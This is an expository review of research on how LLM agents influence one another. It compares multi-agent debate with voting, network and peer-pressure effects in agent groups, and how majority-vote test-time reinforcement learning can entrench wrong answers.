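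When Zhao and colleagues ran the same procedure on two models, debate did no better than a vote for the older Qwen2.5 3B, but it did better for Qwen3 4B. With equal computing budgets, Qwen3 averaged 74.8 percent over eight sets of questions with debate and 71.6 percent with a vote among 20 answers. Most of that gain came from 60 questions about morality, on which the score rose from 30 to 50 percent. The average gain on the other seven sets was under one point. One would not expect checking to help most on moral questions, so this comparison is better evidence that debate helps than that it helps through checking.

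A debate cannot recover a correct answer that no model proposes, which is the argument for more varied first answers. Zhu and colleagues sample extra answers and start the debate with as many different ones as possible. If a model finds the correct answer 20 percent of the time, it appears among three samples 49 percent of the time and among ten samples 89 percent of the time. The method changes the answers that models start with, but not whether discussion moves them toward the correct one.

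But variety has a drawback on easy questions. If seven of ten samples are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, choosing four different answers cuts the right answer's share from 70 to 25 percent. Zhu and colleagues' proof assumes that more distinct answers never lower the chance of success, which is false in this case. Their two changes did beat ordinary debate and voting on six benchmarks, so the assumption may hold often enough on hard questions. Zhao and colleagues choose varied agents instead of varied answers. They make many slightly altered copies of a model by adding random noise to its weights, then pick a team whose members tend to succeed on different questions. The members can then still all give the same right answer to an easy question.

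### A theorem in favour of debate

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove that debate beats a vote on the agents' first answers. In their model, each response reflects an interpretation of the task, and an agent uses Bayes' rule to infer which interpretation best explains everything its peers wrote. One good response can then outweigh several poor ones. Suppose two agents give a wrong answer, and each response is 1.5 times as likely under a wrong interpretation as under the right one, while a third agent gives a proof that is 10 times as likely under the right one. The odds are 10 to 2.25 in favour of the right interpretation, although the vote is two to one against it.

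The theorem assumes that at least one first response fits the right interpretation best, that the task fits that interpretation better than any other, and that the agents' responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed. Copies of one model can easily misread the task in the same way, and after a round of discussion their responses are no longer independent. One good response may also not be enough to outweigh the others. If the third agent's response were only 1.5 times as likely under the right interpretation, the odds would be 1.5 to 2.25, and the wrong interpretation would still be more likely.

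The experiments used seven copies of a model and up to ten rounds. The table shows accuracy with a vote and then with debate.

| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (which response follows the instruction) | 77.8% → 81.8% | 66.2% → 69.8% | 60.3% → 62.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 72.0% → 74.3% | 62.4% → 58.5% | 53.9% → 55.3% |
| JudgeBench (which response is better) | 66.1% → 68.1% | 59.5% → 59.7% | 60.8% → 58.9% |
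| BIG-Bench (reasoning) | 81.5% → 82.3% | 76.6% → 72.2% | 81.8% → 74.0% |

Across all 22 combinations of model and task, debate scored higher than a vote in 15, lower in six and the same in one. Most of the differences are smaller than the standard errors, so the overall pattern matters more than any single figure. Gemini, the strongest model, gained on all six tasks. The weaker models lost the most on BIG-Bench, where a vote already did well. On JudgeBench, the seven agents in most groups were all right or all wrong within two rounds. Neutral copying produces a similar split, but the Gemini groups ended up right more often than a vote would have.

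Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the two theorems describe different situations. Discussion is neutral when identical agents only exchange answers, but it can correct the others when one agent has a recognisably better response. Their method therefore starts a discussion only when it seems needed. One agent answers alone. If the model's probabilities for the words of that answer are low or widely spread, the program brings in a critic and then, if confidence stays low, other agents one at a time. On 2,000 answers to mathematics problems, the most confident answers by this measure were right 85.5 percent of the time and the least confident 50.9 percent.

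| Gemini 2.0 Flash on MATH-500 | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote among seven | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Debate among three | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Discussion only when unsure | 87.2% | 1,100 |

The method answered four more of the 500 questions correctly than the vote did. Its saving in tokens is much clearer, since it used about a fifth as many as the vote and a tenth as many as the debate.

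### Judges who deliberate

In AI safety research, "debate" often refers instead to a setup in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge who takes no part in the argument decides between them. Researchers hope this could let people supervise models that know more than they do. If there are several judges, they can discuss the case like a jury, which again raises the question of whether discussion moves a group toward the correct answer.

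*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested such juries on little-known facts about science and technology. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one. Panels of three or seven models read the arguments, gave verdicts, discussed them for three rounds and gave final verdicts. The prompts assigned each judge a true or false general belief about the topic, so that one side outnumbered the other by a single judge. Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and others combined models from three companies and used different personas.

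| Panel | Right judges in the minority who gave up their answer | Wrong judges in the minority who were corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels made up of copies of one model, minority judges switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The right ones were at least as confident before the discussion, averaging 81.5 out of 100 in the three-judge panels, compared with 78.7 for the wrong ones. In panels that mixed different models, minority judges switched more often when they were wrong, although with three judges this reversal could be due to chance.

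Accuracy followed the same pattern. Discussion raised it from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in mixed panels of seven. In panels of seven copies of the same model, it fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, which could be chance. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus clearly lowered accuracy, from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Most of that drop occurred in panels that had started with a correct majority.

Judges told to hold a false belief may have kept it because they were following instructions, which would make wrong judges look harder to correct than they are. The mixed panels differed from the others in both models and personas, so either difference could have caused the improvement.

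Carro and colleagues also ran the test with 507 people across five experiments. People who read a debate alone improved their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In the discussion groups, two to four people read the arguments and then discussed the case with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent after reading and was 62.2 percent after the discussion. The best result came from combining the verdicts people gave after reading, weighted by their stated confidence, which raised group accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. People's improvement therefore seems to have come from reading the arguments, with no measurable benefit from discussion. The models gained less from the arguments, perhaps because they already knew many of the facts. Without assigned beliefs, most of the commercial models were right about 85 percent of the time or more before reading anything.

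### Where discussion has helped

Discussion beats a vote most consistently on LLMBar, where it improved the results of all four models that Hu and colleagues tested. In this benchmark, a judge decides which of two responses follows an instruction. If one agent points out that the instruction asked for three examples and a response gives only two, the others can confirm this by counting. The criticism then gives them a reason to change their answer, however many of them had missed the fault.

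Answers in mathematics can also be checked, but debate has had mixed results there. On the hardest problems in Yoa and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 mini scored 86.4 percent with debate and 84.7 percent with a vote, but on MATH-500 Gemini scored far lower with debate than with a vote. Models that make mistakes tend to reach different wrong answers, so a vote is already accurate and leaves debate few errors to correct. Debate also depends on the models checking each other's calculations, because a model that accepts a faulty one just adds a vote for the wrong answer.

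When a question depends on recall, models have less to check in each other's answers. A model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed learns little from a peer's reasons for naming a year, so it relies mainly on how many peers give the same answer. Discussion can still help if one agent knows something the others don't and can support it, which may be why pairs of different models did well on cultural norms. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge missing information.

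Questions of opinion have no correct answer for discussion to reveal. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 political and social questions. Models instructed to reply in a friendly tone reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of replies, depending on the group, compared with 10 to 19 percent when the instructed tone was hostile. Yet in every kind of group, more than 92 percent of final choices were the same as the first ones, so the tone of the replies was a poor guide to whether a model had changed its position. The groups were too small to contain a large majority, which may be one reason so few models moved.

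## Whose answers influence the group most, and does the network matter?

In most debate experiments, every agent reads every other agent's answer. In a larger system, an agent may read only a few peers' answers, and some agents may have far more readers than others. The pattern of who reads whom is the group's *network*. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of how beliefs spread through a network. Each agent repeatedly replaces its belief with a weighted average of its own belief and those of its neighbours, the peers it is linked to.

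### Influence as repeated averaging

Suppose agents A, B and C each estimate how likely a claim is to be true, and average their estimates with these weights.

| Agent | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A starts at 20 percent, and B and C start at 80. After one round, A moves to 0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.1 × 80, or 32 percent, while B and C move to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 80, or 50 percent. The gap between A and the others shrinks from 60 points to 18, and each further round multiplies it by 0.3. All three soon settle at about 37 percent, so the group ends up thinking the claim unlikely even though two of the three agents began by thinking it likely.

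An agent's influence, π, is the share of the consensus that comes from its starting belief. To calculate it, take every agent that listens to it, itself included, multiply that listener's influence by the weight it gives the agent, and add up the results:

$$\pi_A = 0.8\,\pi_A + 0.5\,\pi_B + 0.5\,\pi_C, \qquad \pi_B = 0.1\,\pi_A + 0.5\,\pi_B, \qquad \pi_C = 0.1\,\pi_A + 0.5\,\pi_C.$$

B and C therefore each have a fifth of A's influence. Since the three shares add up to 1, A's is 1/1.4, or 71 percent, and the others have 14 percent each. A's share is this large partly because of the weight A gives itself. If A gave itself a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each, its influence would fall to 50 percent, even though B and C still gave it the same weight as before.

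The economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson worked out when such a group finds the truth, assuming each agent starts with an estimate that is right on average but contains an independent error. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found a growing crowd converges to the truth if and only if no single agent stays too influential. If everyone has equal influence, the errors cancel out as the crowd grows. But suppose A keeps its weight of 0.8 on itself and splits the other 0.2 among a thousand followers, who each give equal weight to A and themselves. A's influence is still 71 percent, so its error never cancels out, and the consensus is no more precise than the average of two independent agents' estimates, however many followers join. For copies of a language model, even equal influence would not be enough, because their errors are correlated.

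### Do language models average?

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested the averaging rule on eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The prompt showed a model an estimate it had supposedly just given, such as 50 percent, then another participant's estimate, and asked for an updated number. The experiment covered 45 claims, divided equally among true claims, popular myths and unsettled claims. It combined seven starting estimates with seven peer estimates and four wordings of the peer's message. Including control prompts that mentioned no peer, it produced 73,080 measurements.

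Each answer reveals how much weight the model gave its peer:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{new estimate} - \text{old estimate}}{\text{peer's estimate} - \text{old estimate}}.$$

A model that moves from 50 to 59 percent after a peer says 80 has given the peer a weight of 0.3. Averaging requires a weight between 0 and 1. When the two estimates were at least 30 points apart, models moved away from the peer, giving it a negative weight, in 5 to 24 percent of answers, depending on the model. Models also changed their estimates when the prompt only asked them to reconsider, so not all of this movement was a reaction to the peer. Between 22 and 68 percent of all answers fell outside the range between the two estimates, but only 4 to 38 percent did after allowing for the changes that occurred without a peer.

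Dhayalkar then put 12 live agents on four kinds of network: one that linked everyone, a ring, a star with one agent at the centre, and a "small world" of mostly local links with a few shortcuts. Across 640 groups, changing the network moved a model's final belief in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82. Simulations of 10,000 agents, whose reactions were based on the measured answers, gave a similar result on 27 networks. Neither the network's connectivity nor the average number of links per agent explained any of the variation in the final average belief.

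The model's own drift mattered far more. Groups of the two smallest Qwen models ended with the same average belief whether they started at 30 or 70 percent. Live groups of Qwen2.5-7B finished 73 percent confident in false claims, while groups of Llama 3.1 8B finished at 14 percent. These figures come from only two myths, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that people use 10 percent of their brains, so they are weak evidence of how often each model's groups would believe false claims in general.

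The drift is a serious problem for DeGroot's model, in which a group cannot end up outside the range of its members' starting beliefs. Network shape's lack of effect is less of a problem, because the model predicts little effect on this measure. If thousands of agents receive their starting beliefs at random, the well-connected ones have about the same average belief as everyone else, so their extra influence hardly changes the result. In the model, connectivity mainly determines how quickly agents agree. Shape would affect the final average if the best-informed agents were at the centre or edge of the network, but Dhayalkar's experiments varied the average starting belief, not where the best-informed agents were placed.

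### When contact decides whether a group agrees

Network shape has a much larger effect on whether a group agrees at all. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) had groups of ten agents play a naming game with meaningless labels for 200 rounds. A program paired agents either at random or only with agents that had assigned similar probabilities to the labels in the previous round. Copies of Qwen2.5-32B that remembered past games ended in agreement in all 18 runs with random pairing. With similarity pairing, they never agreed in any of 126 runs, although every agent played in every round.

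Similarity pairing creates a feedback loop. Two agents that both favour "vel" keep meeting each other, which strengthens their preference and makes them less likely to meet an agent that favours "sol". The loop can also leave some agents without partners. In groups that mixed four small models, 21 of 126 runs with memory ended in agreement under similarity pairing. When Saab and Abdallah kept the same agents active in each round but shuffled their partners, 31 runs did. When they also spread the same number of games across all the agents, 78 did.

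When agents were paired at random and had no record of their partners' labels, none of the 45 groups ended in agreement.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave each Gemini agent three neighbours and found that the effect of memory depends on the network. They compared four networks with short paths between any two agents with four that had tighter clusters or more central agents. The table gives the number of games before the variety of names stopped falling.

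| Games each agent remembered | Short paths | Clustered or centralised |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 419 | 926 |
| 10 | 615 | 190 |

When agents remembered ten games, the clustered networks settled three times as fast, but they tended to settle on several names. Neighbours in a cluster keep repeating the same name to one another, and a long memory makes that name hard to displace. Agents that linked different parts of a network heard conflicting names and matched their partners less often than other agents. At every memory length, clustered networks kept more names in use.

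Saab and Abdallah also tested questions that have correct answers. Six copies of Qwen2.5-7B exchanged only their answer letters for 20 rounds on 100 MMLU questions, chosen because the model's answers to them were uncertain.

| Who met whom | All agents right | All agents wrong, with the same answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 13.8% | 27.8% | 33.9% |
| Only similar agents | 8.0% | 18.0% | 33.3% |
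| Agents from different groups first | 12.5% | 29.5% | 33.6% |

The pairing rule changed how often the agents agreed on an answer, right or wrong, but barely changed how many of them were right. This fits Dhayalkar's result, because an average belief can stay the same while a group goes from divided to unanimous. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies therefore comes from measuring different outcomes.

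The tasks differ too. Copies of a model share its leanings about the Great Wall, so they all drift the same way. Some of Dhayalkar's simulated networks were not fully connected, but separate groups with the same drift will reach the same belief without any contact. With meaningless labels, there is no shared drift, so separate groups can easily settle on different choices. Dhayalkar's links also stayed fixed while beliefs changed, whereas under Saab and Abdallah's similarity rule, early disagreements kept agents apart. A network probably matters most when agents have no strong preference and their current opinions determine whom they meet next.

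### Being seen and being followed

A link shows that one agent can read another. It doesn't show that the reader will change its answer. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu and colleagues distinguish an agent's exposure to its peers from the influence they actually have on it. They give each peer j a score $s_{ij}$ for reader i, which is higher if i has received more messages from j and if j is more central in the network. The peer's share of influence is then

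$$C_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}^{1/a}}{\sum_k s_{ik}^{1/a}},$$

where a is the width of the reader's attention. Suppose three peers have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a = 1, these are also their shares of influence. At a = 0.3, the shares become 81, 15 and 4 percent, so the reader mostly follows one peer although it can see all three. At a = 3, they are 39, 33 and 29 percent.

Liu and colleagues prove that if attention is narrow enough and nearly everyone's top-scoring peer is the same agent, the consensus is no more precise than the average of eight independent agents, however large the group is. Wide attention gives the full benefit of group size only if every agent has the same number of links. By their formula, with wide attention, the consensus of 100 agents in a ring is as precise as the average of 100 independent agents, but in a star it is only as precise as the average of about four. As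 a remedy, they propose lowering a source's weight whenever it attracts more than an equal share of the group's attention.

In their experiments with language models, however, the software uses the formula to choose which peers' messages each agent sees. The experimenters therefore imposed the narrow attention, and a model that saw every message might spread its attention differently.

Saab and Abdallah measured how often agents adopted the labels they saw. In one mixed group, agents running the model Yi and agents running other models each saw the other side's differing label about a thousand times. The Yi agents adopted the other label in 1.5 to 3 percent of cases, and the others adopted Yi's in 0.4 to 5.7 percent. The group kept ending in the same eight-to-two split. Groups of only Yi agents agreed easily, so the failure came from the combination of models, and adding links to the network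 would probably not have helped.

Models also differ in how much peer disagreement it takes to change their answers. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) asked agents yes-or-no questions about topics such as green energy and told them what share of their peers had given the opposite answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70 percent of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini could change its answer when only a minority did. Both models are old, but if newer models differ in the same way, the more resistant model would have more influence from the same position in the network.

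### Do stronger models lead?

*Who Is the Influencer?* tested whether stronger models have this advantage by mixing models of one family in a naming game. The agents chose among meaningless five-letter labels, and the experimenters filled each agent's memory with its own model's label before the game. In each interaction, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory. The table shows results for groups of 24 agents, half running a stronger model and half a weaker one, with 48 games for each pair of models.

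| Stronger and weaker model | Games won by the stronger model's label |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 E4B | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B and Qwen 3.5 35B | 83% |

In each of seven families, the experimenters also mixed three models from the same family. The strongest model's label won most often and the weakest model's least often in every family. This advantage largely disappeared when they mixed three models of similar size from different families. Gemma 4 31B won 39 percent of games, Qwen 2.5 32B won 36 percent and Qwen 3.5 27B won 25 percent, not far from the 33 percent expected by chance.

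The stronger models' advantage seems to come from their greater tendency to repeat the majority label in their own memories, not from being right, since no label was better than another. The experimenters measured this tendency as w, which plays the same role as D in the formula for conformist copying. Larger models had a higher w in all three families where it was measured. When one label makes up 60 percent of a model's memory, Gemma 4 31B (w = 3.44) outputs that label 77 percent of the time, and the smaller E4B (w = 2.52) does so 72 percent of the time.

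The larger model therefore follows the majority in its memory more strongly, but at the start that majority is its own label, so it keeps repeating that label while the smaller models switch between labels. Like agent A in DeGroot's model, it gains influence by keeping its starting position. A longer memory should then help it, and in a contest between Qwen 2.5 32B and 14B, the larger model's share of wins rose from 56 percent with six remembered labels to 92 percent with 40. But if another model's label becomes the majority in its memory, the larger model will repeat that label just as consistently. The experimenters estimated w from the same games whose outcomes it is used to explain, so this account still needs to be tested on new groups.

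The experiments did not include questions with right answers. On such questions, a stronger model's influence would usually help because it is more often right. But a model that influences the group because its answers are consistent would spread its wrong answers as effectively as its right ones.

### Groups of people and agents

Consistency also seems to matter when agents join groups of people. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a game in which random pairs of players wrote one-sentence descriptions of the same abstract shape and earned more when their descriptions were similar. Each group had 24 members and played 40 rounds, and the people knew that any partner might be an AI. The table shows how similar the final descriptions were, on a scale where 1 means the same.

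| AI agents in the group of 24 | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.73 |

The effect did not rise steadily with the number of agents, because agents and people started with different ways of describing the shape. The agents, all copies of one Qwen model, began with similar sentences about triangles and squares. People's descriptions varied more, and they tended to see a whole figure, such as a sitting rabbit. Three agents were too few to sustain their own style, and they appeared to move towards the people's. With eight or twelve agents, each style had enough users to survive, and neither side adapted fully. With 18, people usually met an agent, and the group converged on geometric descriptions.

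People were less willing to adopt a description they thought an AI had written, but more willing to adopt one close to what the rest of the group was saying. The second tendency helped the agents when they made up most of the group. People in that group had conformed without being convinced, since they agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did with theirs.

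Two further tests support the role of consistency. When Chen and colleagues told the agents in a group that included eight of them to keep their wording stable, the final descriptions became about 10 percent less similar. When they used a smaller Qwen model, which varied its descriptions more from round to round, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73, and the agents had less influence on the ideas in the final descriptions.

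The shape of the curve is uncertain, however. Chen and colleagues recruited only enough people for one group at each proportion, and members of a group influence one another, so 24 similar descriptions are not independent results. The small rise with three agents could easily be a difference between two particular groups. The drop with eight is larger but also needs to be replicated.

### Sharing a way of reading the evidence

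An influential agent can change its peers' answers and also what they count as evidence for an answer. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) extends the averaging model to agents that share both their beliefs and their interpretations, meaning what they would expect to see if each answer were true.

In their example, two communities ask whether a vaccine works. In both, 70 percent of people have had it, and each community tracks the share of severe cases that occur among the vaccinated. Community 1 sees 70 percent, as it would if the vaccine did nothing. Community 2 sees 30 percent, which suggests the vaccine protects people. The two communities also have different standards.

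| Share of severe cases expected among the vaccinated | Community 1 | Community 2 | Shared standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the vaccine works | 30% | 5% | 6% |
| If it does not | 70% | 80% | 79% |

Community 2 expects a working vaccine to be almost perfect. It has 90 percent of the influence over interpretations, so repeated averaging brings the shared standard close to its own. Its influence over beliefs is smaller, at 62.5 percent.

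Each new case shifts the odds according to how much more likely it was under one answer than the other. The next table gives the average shift per case in log odds. Positive numbers favour the view that the vaccine works.

| | Each community keeps its own standard | Both use the shared standard |
|---|---|---|
| Community 1's cases | −0.34 | −1.34 |
| Community 2's cases | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Average, weighted 3/8 and 5/8 | +0.03 | −0.33 |

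Both communities become certain that the vaccine works if they share only their beliefs, but certain that it does not if they also share their standards, even though the cases and the influence over beliefs stay the same. Community 1's cases now count four times as heavily against the vaccine, because 70 percent is so far from the 6 percent that the new standard requires. That standard comes from Community 2, which on its own would have concluded that the vaccine works.

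The vaccine protects one community and not the other, so neither conclusion is right for both. When there is a single true answer and every agent already knows exactly what its own data should look like under that answer, sharing interpretations cannot improve the outcome and can make it worse. If some agents misread their data, sharing can correct them when the agent with the most influence over interpretations reads its data accurately, but it can mislead everyone when that agent is mistaken.

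Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides proved these results mathematically but did not test them on language models. The proofs assume that agents never check their interpretations against what they see. Community 2 keeps finding 30 percent of its severe cases among the vaccinated, while its standard allows for either about 5 percent or about 80 percent. An agent that compared these figures would have reason to doubt the standard before passing it on.

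## What happens when a model is trained on the majority answer?

Agents that read one another's answers can lose that influence when the conversation ends. A developer can make it last by training a model to give whatever answer most of its copies gave. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced a method of this kind called *test-time reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights so that outputs that earned a reward become more likely. Usually a program needs the right answers to decide which outputs to reward, but this method holds a vote instead. It repeats four steps for each question:

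1. The model answers the question 64 times.
2. A program finds the modal answer and treats it as correct. Such an answer, which nobody has checked, is a *pseudo-label*.
3. The program keeps 32 of the samples and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
4. The program adjusts the weights to make the rewarded samples more likely, and the updated model answers again.

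Training a model on its own majority answer is social learning among samples of that model. Although no sample reads another, an answer is rewarded only if enough other samples gave it too, and these rewards change the weights that generate the next samples.

In the first experiments, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the test questions without the answers. Its score rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent on GPQA. The researchers also found that a trained model could beat a majority vote among the original model's answers, which might seem like the upper limit. This is possible because practice on one question may help with another, and a better model then produces better votes.

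Much of the gain probably came from drawing out ability that the models already had. In a comparison in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), the method raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2024 from 0 to 36.4 percent. In *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement*, Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) started from an instruction-tuned version of the model that already scored 74.4 percent, and its score didn't change. Its average over five sets of competition problems rose only from 52.0 to 52.7 percent. But they trained it for a single pass on other problems, so the two results are not directly comparable.

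### Why the largest share grows

A simple model of the training assumes that each answer's share of the samples grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. This is the *replicator equation*, which biologists use for competing types in a population:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $x_i$ is the share of answer i, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. If the modal answer has share p, it earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so the average reward is p. The modal answer's share therefore grows at the rate p(1 − p), and any other answer with share q shrinks at the rate pq. Neither rate depends on which answer is right.

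Suppose 35 percent of the samples give the correct answer, 40 percent give one wrong answer, and the other 25 percent are scattered over many other wrong answers. If each update moves the shares by half the rates above, the first update raises the leading wrong answer's share by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points.

| Updates | Leading wrong answer | Correct answer | Scattered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
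| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 3 | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| 5 | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The average reward equals the leading answer's share, so a developer would see it rise from 0.40 to nearly 1 while accuracy fell from 35 percent to almost nothing. If the correct answer had started at 40 percent and the wrong one at 35, the same training would have made the model right nearly every time. Random copying leaves the average share of correct answers unchanged, but rewarding the most common answer turns a five-point lead into near unanimity.

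The training algorithm in most of these experiments, GRPO, also rescales the rewards within each question. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, show that if a fraction f of the samples match the pseudo-label, each of them gets a push of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

Each sample that matches the majority answer gets a weight of 0.33 when 90 percent of the samples agree, 1.2 when 40 percent do, and 3 when only 10 percent do. The algorithm therefore reinforces each matching sample most strongly when the majority is weakest, which is when the majority answer is least likely to be right.

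### What a small number of samples changes

The table assumes that the vote always picks the model's most frequent answer, but a vote among few samples can pick a different one. If the model gives the wrong answer 40 percent of the time and the correct answer 35 percent, the correct answer beats the wrong one in about 44 percent of votes among 8 samples, 32 percent among 64, 18 percent among 256 and 3 percent among 1,000 (counting a tie as half a win).

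Chance in an early vote can decide the outcome. If the correct answer happens to win the first vote and the update is as large as in the table, its share rises to 46 percent and the wrong answer's falls to 33 percent. The correct answer then wins the next vote among 64 samples about 89 percent of the time. Chance can also cause a correct answer that was narrowly ahead to lose its lead. Real updates are much smaller, so many votes contribute before either answer has a clear lead, and on average they favour the answer that started with the larger share.

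Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these accidents from cases where the model's modal answer is itself wrong. If there are two possible answers and the model gives one of them with probability ½ + γ, the chance that a vote among m samples picks the other is at most

$$e^{-2m\gamma^2}.$$

For a model that splits 70 to 30, γ is 0.2, and the limit is 7.7 percent with 32 samples and 0.6 percent with 64. As in any vote among copies, extra samples cannot correct the most common answer if it is wrong.

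### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Wang and colleagues recorded such a case with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025. Almost none of its pseudo-labels were right, yet the average share of samples giving the most common answer rose towards 100 percent. Accuracy fell from only 0.8 percent to zero, so this run shows the mechanism more clearly than the damage, which is easier to see in the full results. The table gives accuracy before and after majority-vote training, including on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

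| Model | AMC | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.0% → 33.6% | 50.7% → 62.3% | 0.8% → collapse | 39.5% → 10.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.5% → 29.9% | 40.3% → 57.4% | 0.3% → collapse | 43.5% → collapse |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.3% → 44.8% | 63.5% → 70.9% | 2.4% → 3.3% | 53.6% → 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% → 52.7% | 74.0% → 79.5% | 6.1% → 17.4% | 72.4% → 76.1% |

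The same training improved the smallest model's performance on two benchmarks and ruined it on two others. Initial accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, because the model started out more accurate on MMLU-Pro, where it got worse, than on AMC, where it improved. MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice, so wrong answers can match more easily than when a model has to produce a number. Training on MMLU-Pro also ran for about five times as many updates as training on MATH-500, which gave any wrong majority answer more time to take over.

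A model can also learn to give the same answer to different questions. The replicator equation misses this because it treats each question separately. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested majority-vote training and similar methods on several models. Accuracy often rose at first and then fell sharply. As it fell, the answers quickly became less varied, until a model gave the same final answer to every question in a batch and across batches. The model uses the same weights for all questions, and always giving one answer is an easy way to make its samples agree.

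Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through training. With Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the majority answer to many problems kept changing at first, and 41.1 percent of samples were correct. Once the majority answers stopped changing, only 3.3 percent were correct. They call the early period, when the correct answer can still win votes, the *extinction window*. After that, the correct answer appears too rarely to be rewarded, so the model seldom recovered on problems where it had got worse.

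Across three models and two benchmarks, 21.6 percent of problems "degraded" and 0.7 percent were "learned". This 31-to-1 ratio exaggerates the harm because the threshold for "learned" is stricter. A problem counts as learned only if its accuracy rises from below 15 percent to at least 50 percent, so one that rises from 30 to 100 percent counts as "stable". A problem can count as degraded after a fall of little more than 20 percentage points.

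The figures for Llama on MATH-500 are also hard to reconcile. Lin and colleagues report that 60.2 percent of problems got worse but that overall accuracy rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent. If we take their categories at face value, at most about 45 percent of answers could have been right at the end, so the higher score probably comes from an earlier point in training. Losses were much smaller in stronger models, with 15.8 percent of MATH-500 problems getting worse for Qwen2.5-7B. They were also smaller on very hard problems, where a weak model has few correct answers to lose.

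Difficulty affects the results of training because the majority is wrong more often on harder questions. Liao and colleagues found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply from MATH-500 to AMC to AIME 2024. Within MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also gained less from training on harder questions. Its accuracy rose from 25.9 to 95.0 percent on the easiest of five levels, but only from 22.3 to 47.0 percent on the hardest. Single-answer accuracy before training was similar on these two levels, so it was a poor guide to how much the model would gain.

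### What a remedy would need to know

Suppose a model's samples split 40, 35 and 25 percent on two questions, as in the example, but the 40 percent answer is right on one and the 35 percent answer is right on the other. A rule that uses only vote counts must treat both questions alike, so it cannot choose correctly on both. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related limit: a majority-vote reward cannot contain more information about which samples are right than the samples themselves do.

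*CoRE* (2026) uses evidence in the samples that a majority vote discards. It scores each answer by how confident the model was in the samples that produced it and how similar those samples are to one another. If it compares only the final answers, the method reduces to a majority vote. However, a model that makes the same mistake every time will also look confident and coherent.

### Waiting when the vote is close

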